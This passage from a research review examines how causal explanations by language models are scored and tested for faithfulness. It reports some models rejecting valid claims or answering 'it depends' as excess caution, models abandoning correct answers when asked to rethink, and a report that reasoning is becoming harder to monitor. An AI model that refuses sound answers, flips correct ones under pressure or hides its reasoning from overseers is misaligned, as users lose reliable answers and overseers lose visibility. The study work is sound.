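| Yamin and colleagues, extracted graph | Number of events | Accuracy stayed mostly stable |
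| Maasch and colleagues | Complexity of the path | Errors rose, except for o1 |
| Holzer and colleagues, 2025 | Five features together | Score fell from 65.6% to 7.5% |
| Holzer and colleagues, 2026 | Number of steps | Accuracy fell slightly to moderately |

Part of the disagreement comes from shortcuts. In a story told in causal order, a model that always treated the earlier event as the cause would be right regardless of the story's length, so high accuracy on long stories of this kind is not evidence that a model traces the links. The shortcut fails on stories told in reverse order, where accuracy did fall with length.

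The studies also differ in what a correct answer requires. Deciding which of two events came first in a chain is possible while ignoring most of the links between them. Estimating a total effect requires every link, and one bad estimate makes the result wrong. The effect of length also depends on whether whole chains or individual links are judged. In the climate study by Allein and colleagues, longer chains were less likely to pass as a whole, but the share of individual links that passed did not fall consistently with length.

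Yamin and colleagues also tested branching stories, in which one event had several effects or several events shared an effect. GPT-4o did somewhat worse on these than on simple chains, but the drop was much smaller than when the order was reversed. For the CauseNet stories, extracting a graph did not help much with branching, although it had helped with everything else.

Models also differ in how well they handle longer chains. In the software study by Lu and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 Plus did worse as faults spread further, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 continued to do well. In the drug study, o4-mini lost only a few points on deeper deletions once it could read the mechanism. Both results fit the calculation above, in which a more reliable model can handle longer chains before its accuracy drops noticeably.

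Yamin and colleagues' stories would be easy to rerun on the models of late 2026. A useful version would lengthen the same story one link at a time, tell it in both orders, and ask about every link as well as the two ends. If a model got 99% of the links right, it should follow about 90% of ten-link chains. A much lower figure would mean that it was failing to combine links it had got right individually.

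## What counts as a correct chain

All of these scores depend on which answers a test accepts. Most tests compare a model's answer with one reference path, even when other paths or levels of detail would be just as correct. The antibiotic ceftriaxone shows how much the method of comparison matters. The simplified path given earlier was:

ceftriaxone → PBP2 activity → wall building → bacterial survival → infection

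The table shows how three automatic methods would score four other answers. Exact match requires the same steps as the reference path, in the same order. Step matching counts how many of the three intermediate steps the answer includes. Direction matching ignores steps that are not in the reference path and checks whether the remaining arrows point the right way.

| Steps between ceftriaxone and infection | Is it true? | Exact match | Steps matched | Directions matched |
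|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall building | Yes, but brief | No | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| PBP3 activity → wall building → bacterial survival | Yes | No | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| bacterial survival → wall building | No, wrong order | No | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| protein production | No | No | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

PBP3 is a related protein that ceftriaxone also blocks. Some antibiotics work by stopping bacteria from making proteins, but ceftriaxone does not.

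Exact match rejects all four answers, although two are true. Step matching gives a true answer the same score as one with the events in the wrong order. Direction matching gives full marks to a false answer, because the only arrow left runs from the drug to the disease. Edge F1, the link score from the software studies, would give zero to both the brief true answer and the false one. People or other models can judge the answers instead, but they may not agree.

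### Exact match in organic chemistry

Exact match should work better in organic chemistry than in most subjects, because a reaction neither creates nor destroys atoms or electrons and every step has to balance. Shao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *UMR*, give the example of ammonia reacting with methyl bromide:

NH₃ + CH₃Br → CH₃NH₃⁺ + Br⁻

The nitrogen uses a spare pair of electrons to bond with the carbon, while the bromine leaves with the pair that had bonded it to the carbon. If a model described only the new bond, the carbon would end up with five bonds, which is impossible. A program can catch that mistake without having the right answer to compare against.

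*Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (Dang, Tang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced FukuyamaBench, a set of 319 problems from a Japanese workbook. Chemists often leave out obvious steps, so a model has to match only certain checkpoints from the book's solution, in the same order. These include the result of any step that makes or breaks a bond between two carbon atoms. The rules usually merge consecutive steps that only move hydrogen ions.

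The table gives the percentage of problems on which models matched every checkpoint. In the harder version of the task, the models also had to predict the product. The last two rows come from a November 2026 study by Shao and colleagues.

| Model | Product given? | Introductory (78) | Graduate (131) | Research (110) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | No | 10.0 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro (2025) | No | 22.3 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
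| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.8 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Yes | 44.9 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | Yes | 29.5 | 22.9 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with a checker | Yes | 47.4 | 26.7 | 10.0 |

These scores are low partly because a single wrong step makes the whole path count as wrong, as *Teaching Language Models Mechanistic Explainability Through MechSMILES* (2025) also describes. On the introductory problems, Gemini 3.0 Pro predicted the next structure correctly 49.8% of the time when it received the correct structure at each step.

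Without the checker, GPT-6.2 Astra surprisingly matched slightly fewer paths than Gemini 3.0 Pro, although it is about a year newer. It matched 62 of the 319 paths (19.4%), while Gemini's percentages work out at about 67 (21%). The two studies ran their models differently, which could explain the gap. Gemini may also have had an advantage, because Dang and colleagues used it to turn the workbook's drawings into text and to draft the checkpoints. Experts corrected its work, but the reference paths may still resemble Gemini's own output, for example in which steps they list.

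Dang and colleagues warn that exact match may "under-credit alternative but chemically plausible pathways". The drug study had a similar problem when it marked the answer "partially blocked" wrong even though the drug had another real route. Listing alternatives in advance helps, but the FukuyamaBench scorer accepts only the alternative steps that someone thought to include.

A model can also lose marks because of how it writes its answer. Dang and colleagues trained one model that got 59% of checkpoints right but matched fewer whole paths than it had before training. They attribute this to its habit of writing too many steps. On one research problem, GPT-6.2 Astra listed an ingredient that had not yet reacted among the products of several steps, which interfered with the matching. It also made a real mistake, describing a double bond in words but writing a single bond in the structure. It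 matched none of the three checkpoints, and a reader could not tell from the score alone how much each fault contributed.

### Paths that balance but do not match

The checker in the last row of the table is a program that Shao and colleagues wrote. The model proposes how electrons move, and the program either works out the resulting molecules or rejects the step and returns the reason. After a rejection, the model can try again from the last valid point.

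All 306 paths that GPT-6.2 Astra submitted through the checker balanced at every step, but only 83 matched the reference path. The other 223 obeyed the checker's rules and still missed at least one checkpoint. This can happen because a molecule often has several places where it could react, and each may lead to a balanced path. Balance alone doesn't show which path a reaction takes, so chemists also need evidence such as its speed under different conditions or where a labelled atom ends up. The valid routes on software maps in Riddell and colleagues' study had the same limitation.

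Some of the 223 paths may be reasonable alternatives, and others may be reactions that would never happen under the stated conditions. A chemist would have to read them to tell which are which. The model agreed with the book on 26.0% of the problems (83 of 319), but the share it got right could be higher.

The checker raised the number of matched paths from 62 to 83, but the model missed 29 paths with the checker that it matched without it. It matched 50 paths only with the checker and 33 both ways. If the checker made no difference, a split as uneven as 50 to 29 would occur only about 2% of the time. But the model also processed 68 times as much text when using the checker, so some of the gain may come from the extra processing.

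The right path would remain uncertain even with a larger set of reference paths. In *Learning Transferable Reaction Mechanisms from Visual Chemical Knowledge*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,184 paths from figures in 417 journal papers. Three chemists checked each path against the original figure. This ensures that the copy is accurate, but the figure shows what the original researchers believed had happened. Without being told the product, the best specialised model in the study predicted 12.7% of the steps and 2.5% of the whole paths correctly.

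### Partial credit for steps

Partial credit distinguishes an answer with one mistake from an answer with nothing right. *oMeBench* (Xu and Zhang, October 2025) introduced a detailed version of partial credit. Its collection contains over 10,000 annotated steps, but most are training material that Gemini 2.5 Pro helped generate by varying parts of known reactions. The test has 196 reactions with 858 steps. Gemini extracted these from textbooks and databases, and experts had to correct 189 of the 196 reactions.

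For each step, the model names the type of change from a list of 30 and writes the resulting molecule. A program lines up the model's steps with the reference steps, leaving gaps where one side has a step that the other lacks. It then calculates:

Credit for a step = weight × similarity, if the type is right

Credit for a step = 0, if the type is wrong

The similarity is 1 for identical molecules. For different molecules, it is the number of small structural features they share, divided by the number found in at least one of them. A similarity below 0.6 counts as zero. The weights add up to 1 for each reaction, and harder steps weigh more. In one four-step reaction, the step that closes a ring has a weight of 0.57, so a model that got only that step right would score higher (57%) than one that got only the other three right (43%).

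Xu and Zhang later added newer models. The table gives their results as percentages.

| Model | Right type of step | Score, identical molecules only | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 20.3 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 51.9 | 23.6 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 57.8 | 34.9 | 37.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 66.6 | 42.6 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (2026) | 63.5 | 47.6 | 51.3 |

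Models have improved quickly on this test. GPT-5.5 named more types of step correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro but had a lower overall score, so which model is best depends on how the test is scored.

Requiring the right type can catch a wrong mechanism that leads to the correct product. In one example, a model reached the correct product through a negatively charged carbon, where the accepted mechanism has a positively charged one. Endpoint accuracy would have counted that answer as correct. But the rule can also be harsh. In another example, a model called a step a "proton transfer", and the expert reviewer objected that chemists more often call it an elimination. An answer like that gets no credit for the step, even if the molecule is right.

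The size of the partial credit depends on how the program measures similarity. Xu and Zhang tried a second measure, which gives more weight to a molecule's overall shape. GPT-4o's score rose from 5.4% to 15.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 37.9% to 50.4%. The order of the 13 models they compared did not change. Such scores are therefore useful for ranking models, but a score of 50% does not mean that a model got half of the mechanism right.

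Including examples of similar reactions in the prompt also helped a lot. With three such reactions and their mechanisms, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for identical molecules rose from 47.6% to 69.9%. Randomly chosen examples helped very little in the four frontier models that were also tested with them. The similar examples came from templates that chemists had based on the test reactions, so the closest one could be the same reaction with a different side group. Some of the improvement may therefore come from copying a mechanism that was nearly the answer.

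### Agreement in direction

Mohan and Karaletsos chose direction matching for their drug study because medical texts often skip steps or group several under one name. Before changing any links, they tested whether GPT-4o could reproduce 1,000 existing drug mechanisms. A program matched the steps in GPT-4o's answer to those in the reference path by approximate name, then checked whether the arrows between the matched steps pointed the same way in both.

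They described the disease by name, by the molecules or processes directly linked to it, or by both. The table gives the percentages for the mechanisms GPT-4o returned. Steps given in the prompt did not count as matches.

| What the prompt gave | Intermediate steps matched | Directions matched |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the disease | 37 | 90 |
| Linked molecules or processes | 50 | 98 |
| Both | 51 | 98 |

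GPT-4o matched more steps when the prompt described the disease without naming it than when it gave only the name. Mohan and Karaletsos think the description indicated which version of the mechanism they wanted, out of several the model had read. If so, many of the unmatched steps in the first row belong to other correct versions, and 37% understates what GPT-4o knew.

The direction scores probably overstate how well models trace the steps between a cause and its effect. As the table of ceftriaxone answers shows, a chain can pass even if it skips most of the reference path or has no correct intermediate step. When o4-mini wrote mechanisms for deep added links from memory, 98.5% of its directions matched, but about 28% of its mechanisms shared no intermediate step with the reference path. Some of those mechanisms may have used different names for the same steps or followed another real route,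 but the direction score can't be used to tell these from invented ones.

A direction score is meaningful only alongside the number of steps it covers, because a high direction score alone mostly shows that the model did not put the steps it shares with the reference path in the wrong order. A high direction score that also covers many steps would be good evidence that the model knows the mechanism.

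### What human approval is worth

Human judges can accept a correct chain that is missing from the answer key. WikiWhy (Ho and colleagues, 2023) was an early human-judged test in which models explained causal relations taken from Wikipedia. Allein and colleagues point out that it has only one chain for each relation and that its steps can be either noun phrases or whole sentences. Both features make automatic matching unreliable and human judgement more useful.

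But human approval is good evidence only if the judges broadly agree. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two judges. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. When ten students judged o1's climate chains, kappa was 0.084 for whether a chain was intact and 0.035 for whether it was coherent.

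Suppose the students approved three-quarters of the chains. Two people voting at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A kappa of 0.084 would mean the students agreed about 65.7% of the time, only about three percentage points more than chance.

Such low agreement greatly weakens the finding that a majority judged 27 of the 36 chains intact. Imagine four judges who each approve any chain with a probability of 75%, without reading it. The chance that at least three of them approve is:

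4 × 0.75³ × 0.25 + 0.75⁴ = 0.74

Over 36 chains, that comes to about 27, the same number as in the study. Votes unrelated to the quality of individual chains could therefore have produced the same result.

The chains may still have been good. If all 36 were sound and the students made occasional random mistakes, kappa would also be close to zero, because there would be no real differences between the chains for the students to agree on. The votes are compatible with both good and bad chains, so they provide little support for the claim that human evaluation confirmed the chains' quality.

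The students may have disagreed partly because they wanted different amounts of detail. Some expected that chains they wrote themselves would be shorter and simpler than o1's, while others expected longer ones. Allein and colleagues conclude that judges need clear instructions about how much detail to look for.

People can agree much better on narrower questions. Xu and Zhang's chemists reached a kappa of 0.95 when classifying reactions, after years of training and discussions about the criteria. Xiong and colleagues' annotators also agreed fairly well on where each chain broke and why. If Allein and colleagues had asked their students to identify the first faulty link instead of judging the whole chain, the students might have agreed more, and their answers would at least have shown what they disagreed about.

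Replacing human judges with a single model hides disagreement without making the verdict more reliable. Xu and Zhang avoided model judges because they thought models lacked sufficient knowledge of chemistry, and in the biology study by Wei and colleagues, Qwen3-32B gave fairly high marks to explanations with deliberate errors. Programs that apply formal rules, such as symbolic verifiers or Shao and colleagues' checker, are more dependable but check only what the rules cover. They could remove impossible chains first, and experts could then decide which of the remaining ones fit the evidence.

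## What a model's causal explanation can be trusted for

A model's causal explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, accurate if it correctly describes how the outcome came about in the world, and faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. A plausible explanation can be inaccurate, and an accurate one may still be unfaithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned that efforts to make models' explanations more plausible might make them less faithful.

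### One report, three properties

Suppose a model investigates an online shop's failing checkout page, as in the earlier software example. It reports that a full database disk held up payment requests until the page timed out, and that it reached this diagnosis from a disk-space warning. The model could have written the same report in each of the situations below, and each time the report would have only one of the properties.

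| The report is only | What broke the page | What led the model to its diagnosis | What the engineers think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A faulty update to the payment service | Someone had sent the request for help to the database team | It fits what they know, so they believe it |
| Accurate | The full disk | Someone had sent the request for help to the database team | An out-of-date dashboard shows free space, so they reject it |
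| Faithful | A faulty update to the payment service | The disk-space warning | They know that the warning came from a test machine, so they reject it |

A model's explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its diagnosis, which is a separate causal chain from the one that made the page fail. Engineers repairing the page need to know how the full disk caused the failure, while developers who want to know why the model so often blames databases need to know how the warning led to the diagnosis.

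Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". That seems too strong. In the second row of the table, engineers who checked the disk and found it full could safely clear it, however the model had reached its diagnosis. Faithfulness matters more when nobody can check the diagnosis, because the main reason to believe it is then that the model had good grounds, and an unfaithful explanation misstates them.

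The tests described so far measure different properties. Human ratings measure plausibility, but poorly when the judges hardly agree, as with the students who read the climate chains. The ratings also depend on who the judges are. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical terms may convince a lay reader while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. They also cite studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

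Comparing a chain with a reference path measures accuracy, as far as the reference path is correct. Asking a model to reaffirm its own links measures only whether its answers are consistent, which is not one of the three properties.

Researchers have to experiment on the model itself to measure faithfulness. An early attempt, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. A good result for one model on one task is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness in another model or on another task.

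### Editing what a model has written

One such experiment is to change the steps a model has written and see whether its answer changes too. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues did this in *Breaking the Chain* (March 2026), using twelve open models from 2024 and 2025 with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. They switched off the built-in reasoning mode of the models that had one.

The researchers chose tasks in which the model writes down some intermediate steps and a fixed rule then determines the answer. In one task, the model predicts the output of a short program. Suppose the program takes 3, adds 1 to get y, and doubles y. The model should record that y = 4 and answer 8. They then change the record to y = 7 and ask for the answer again. A model that works from the record should now answer 14, while one that still answers 8 has probably worked it out from the program.

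If the model's steps were correct, the researchers introduced an error, as in this example. If the steps were wrong, the researchers replaced them with the correct ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed from the steps, averaged over the twelve models.

| Task | Steps the model writes | Cases | Before the edit | After the edit | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade a student's chemistry answer (RiceChem) | Checklist of points earned | 1,233 | 63 | 58 | 46 |
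| Fact-check a claim (AVeriTeC) | Yes-or-no answers to smaller questions | 178 | 70 | 55 | 46 |
| Check a statement against a table (TabFact) | Query to run on the table | 1,252 | 29 | 48 | 22 |
| Predict a program's output (CRUXEval) | Value of each variable at each line | 788 | 46 | 30 | 23 |

Depending on the task, between a quarter and a half of the answers that had matched the model's own steps no longer matched after the edit. The largest model, Qwen3 235B, was the best at predicting program outputs. Its answers matched its own record 74% of the time but the edited record only 17% of the time, the lowest rate of the twelve models.

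The "before" column can't show that the steps produced the answer, because the model could have arrived at the same steps and answer in two ways:

program → record → answer

record ← program → answer

A model can work out the answer from its record, or it can work out both the record and the answer from the program, much as rain causes both umbrella sales and flooding. In either case, the record contains y = 4 and the answer is 8. Only changing the record can distinguish the two cases, because the answer would change in the first but not in the second.

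The "both times" column is a strict measure. In one published example, the rule was one mark per point, but a model marked four points on the chemistry checklist as earned and gave a grade of 6. (Somov and colleagues describe the checklist as supporting a 6, which seems to be a slip.) When they replaced it with the correct checklist, which had two points, the model gave a 2. The model followed the edit but would still fail the "both times" measure, because its first grade did not match its checklist.

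### Why the models ignored the edits

A model may have a good reason to ignore an edit to the steps. The program in the prompt still adds 1 to 3, so y = 7 is a mistake, and 8 is the right answer to the original question. The standard prompt also contained no warning that someone might change the steps.

Somov and colleagues therefore told the models to treat the steps as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". They conclude, mainly from two eight-billion-parameter models, that such instructions helped only a little. But some larger models improved considerably on fact-checking. Qwen3 32B went from 50% to 76% on the combined measure, and Llama 3.1 70B from 59% to 75%. On program outputs, however, Qwen3 235B stayed at about 15%, so a misunderstanding about which source to trust does not explain its behaviour there.

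The corrections are also hard to reconcile with that excuse. A corrected checklist agrees with the student's answer, so a model has no reason to overrule it, yet the models generally followed corrections less often than they followed introduced errors. This may be because corrections were needed only where the model had misread the material, and it may have misread it the same way again.

The models may also have had trouble applying the rule. To test this, the researchers had eight of the models pass their steps to a program that calculated the answer. The gap between the "before" and "both times" scores mostly fell below three percentage points. The program could have narrowed the gap by doing the arithmetic for the model or by preventing it from taking the answer from anywhere else. The researchers favour the first explanation overall but the second for program outputs, where the models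 that were better at coding had ignored the record most.

Making the answers depend on the steps made them less accurate. With the program, average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on the table task and from 40% to 30% on program outputs. The models had presumably been writing faulty steps and reaching some correct answers without them, so an answer that follows faithfully from the steps can still be wrong.

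Training could also improve accuracy without improving faithfulness. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B to prefer answers that followed the edited steps. On fact-checking, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, and its answers matched its own steps 93% of the time, up from 72%. Its score on the combined measure went from 31% to 29%. Anyone who looked only at whether the steps and the answer agreed would have concluded that the training had worked. (It did work better on chemistry grading, where the combined score rose from 52% to 73%.)

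These tasks differ from explaining a real event because their steps are mostly checklists and queries rather than causal chains. A newer model that reasons at length may also use its steps more. Editing the steps has a general weakness too, since it gives the model text it would not have written.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this by having a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write new continuations of its reasoning on ten hard maths problems. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, then compared the final answers. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. If causal explanations work the same way, the most influential sentence may be the one that sets out a plan to investigate the database, and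 the links listed afterwards may matter less.

### When the reasoning and the verdict disagree

A model's written reasoning can also contradict its conclusion. In pilot runs for a study completed in January 2026, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) saw models correctly observe, for example, that the severity of patients' illness could explain an apparent effect, and then label the causal claim valid. Chang does not report how often this happened on causal questions.

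The main study used 454 short cases and five models, the newest being GPT-5.2. Some models were too sceptical. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted only 40% of the valid claims in the simplest group, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted all of them. In one case, someone struck a match, friction created heat, and the sulphur ignited. Haiku rejected the claim that striking the match caused it to light, on the grounds that oxygen and the chemicals in the match head were also necessary. Its description of the mechanism was reasonable, but its verdict was wrong by any ordinary standard.

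Chang then tested whether the models would change their verdicts on 304 cases about interventions. A user's stated opinion had almost no effect on most models. A message saying that the answer might not be accurate and asking the model to rethink did have an effect. Chang sent this message whether or not the answer was right.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers abandoned |
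|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8 | 87.2 | 100.0 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8 | 84.5 | 64.9 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0 | 61.5 | 33.3 | 37.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7 | 27.3 | 100.0 | 75.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6 | 20.7 | 5.4 | 75.8 |

When asked whether it was sure, Sonnet corrected all of its few wrong answers, but about 96% of the answers it changed had been right. For GPT-5.2 the figure was 58%. For four of the five models, a change of answer was more often a mistake than a correction, so asking a model whether it is sure is a poor way to check an explanation, at least with these models.

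A third finding is less convincing. GPT-5.2 answered "it depends" to 92% of counterfactual questions, which Chang calls paralysis. In one example, Bob presses a button and a machine beeps. GPT-5.2 replies that the machine might have beeped anyway, and Chang treats this as a failure. But the study's own reference answer is "it depends" in a case with the same structure, where Alice presses a button and a light turns on. Some of GPT-5.2's caution was therefore probably justified.

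Chang's remedy is a second model that checks, without seeing the correct answer, whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. It can catch the contradiction in the pilot runs. On 500 maths problems with misleading hints, GPT-5.1 followed the hint 7.8% to 11.4% of the time with other methods and never with this one. With this method, however, it also rejected 12% of correct hints. Chang acknowledges that a model that reasons wrongly but consistently will pass. The editing experiments also showed that agreement between reasoning and verdict doesn't establish that the reasoning produced the verdict.

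*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so there may also be less reasoning to check.

### What a user may infer

How much a piece of evidence should raise a reader's confidence depends on how often a false explanation would pass the same test. Suppose that half of a model's causal chains are true, and that 95% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones are fluent. The chance that a fluent chain is true is then:

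0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51

Now suppose that someone checks the chain against outside evidence, and that 95% of true chains pass but only 20% of false ones do. The chance that a chain which passes is true is:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 0.83

These numbers are invented, but they show why fluency is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. Models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. A fluent causal chain is still useful as a list of things to check, particularly for someone who would not have thought of the payment service.

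A correct answer is better evidence that the model found the cause than that it got the steps right. If clearing the disk brings the checkout page back, the model was probably right about the database. It may still have been wrong about the steps in between, since models often found a faulty service without a verified path to the symptom. Using the explanation to predict what will happen after the shop changes the payment service is especially risky, because that depends on the steps.

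If a model confirms every link in its causal chain when asked again, the links are probably not one-off errors. They could still be false, because the model would also confirm a misconception learned from its training text, and rewording a question can change the answer. A link that the model does not confirm is worth checking first, but it may be true.

A causal chain deserves the most trust when someone has checked each link, and how the links fit together, against evidence from outside the model. In the shop's case, the records should show that the disk filled up before payment requests began to wait, and that the requests began to wait before the page timed out. If the requests were already waiting ten minutes before the disk was full, something else caused the first delays, even though full disks do delay payments. For a general claim with no such records, such as one about climate,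 the reader should check that each link is strong enough to cause the next and that all the links apply to the same setting.

Confirming one of a model's explanations doesn't show that its others are right, because the check doesn't show how the model arrived at the explanation. A company that can't check all of a model's incident reports could check a random sample. If a tenth of the model's reports were wrong, a sample of 30 would be entirely correct only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Thirty correct reports would therefore be good evidence that the model is wrong less than a tenth of the time, as long as later incidents resemble the earlier ones.

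Anyone who edits a model's steps, such as a doctor correcting an item on a diagnostic checklist, should check that the conclusion has changed accordingly. If a fixed rule connects the steps to the conclusion, it is safer to have an ordinary program apply the rule.

### Whether human experts do any better

It may seem unfair to demand fuller explanations from a model than from human experts, who also explain themselves incompletely. A doctor may recognise a disease at a glance and think of the reasons afterwards, and the cyclists who could not draw a working bicycle could still ride one.

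A model's explanation may not need to be faithful in every case. Patients don't usually need to know which memory prompted a diagnosis. They rely on the doctor's training and record, and on tests that can confirm the diagnosis. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly suggest that people using models in high-stakes work evaluate the explanations as arguments, not as accounts of how the model reached its answer.

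The reply does not justify accepting a model's explanation just because it reads well. A detailed, coherent account from a person is some evidence of expertise, because most people could not produce one about a subject they did not know, but a model can produce one on almost any subject. People also seem better at some of the reasoning involved, since they clearly outperformed Gemini 3 Pro (2025) on Li and colleagues' counterfactual questions.

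Models are easier to assess than experts in one respect. Researchers can ask a model the same question a hundred times, or change its notes without it retaining any memory of the original, which they could not do with a doctor.

Neither Somov and colleagues nor Chang gave their tests to people, so nobody knows how experts would compare with the models. Researchers could easily adapt the chemistry task for teachers by giving them a student's answer and a completed checklist with one entry changed, then asking for the grade. Some teachers would add up the points as marked, while others would reread the student's answer, decide that the checklist was wrong and give the original grade, as many of the models did.
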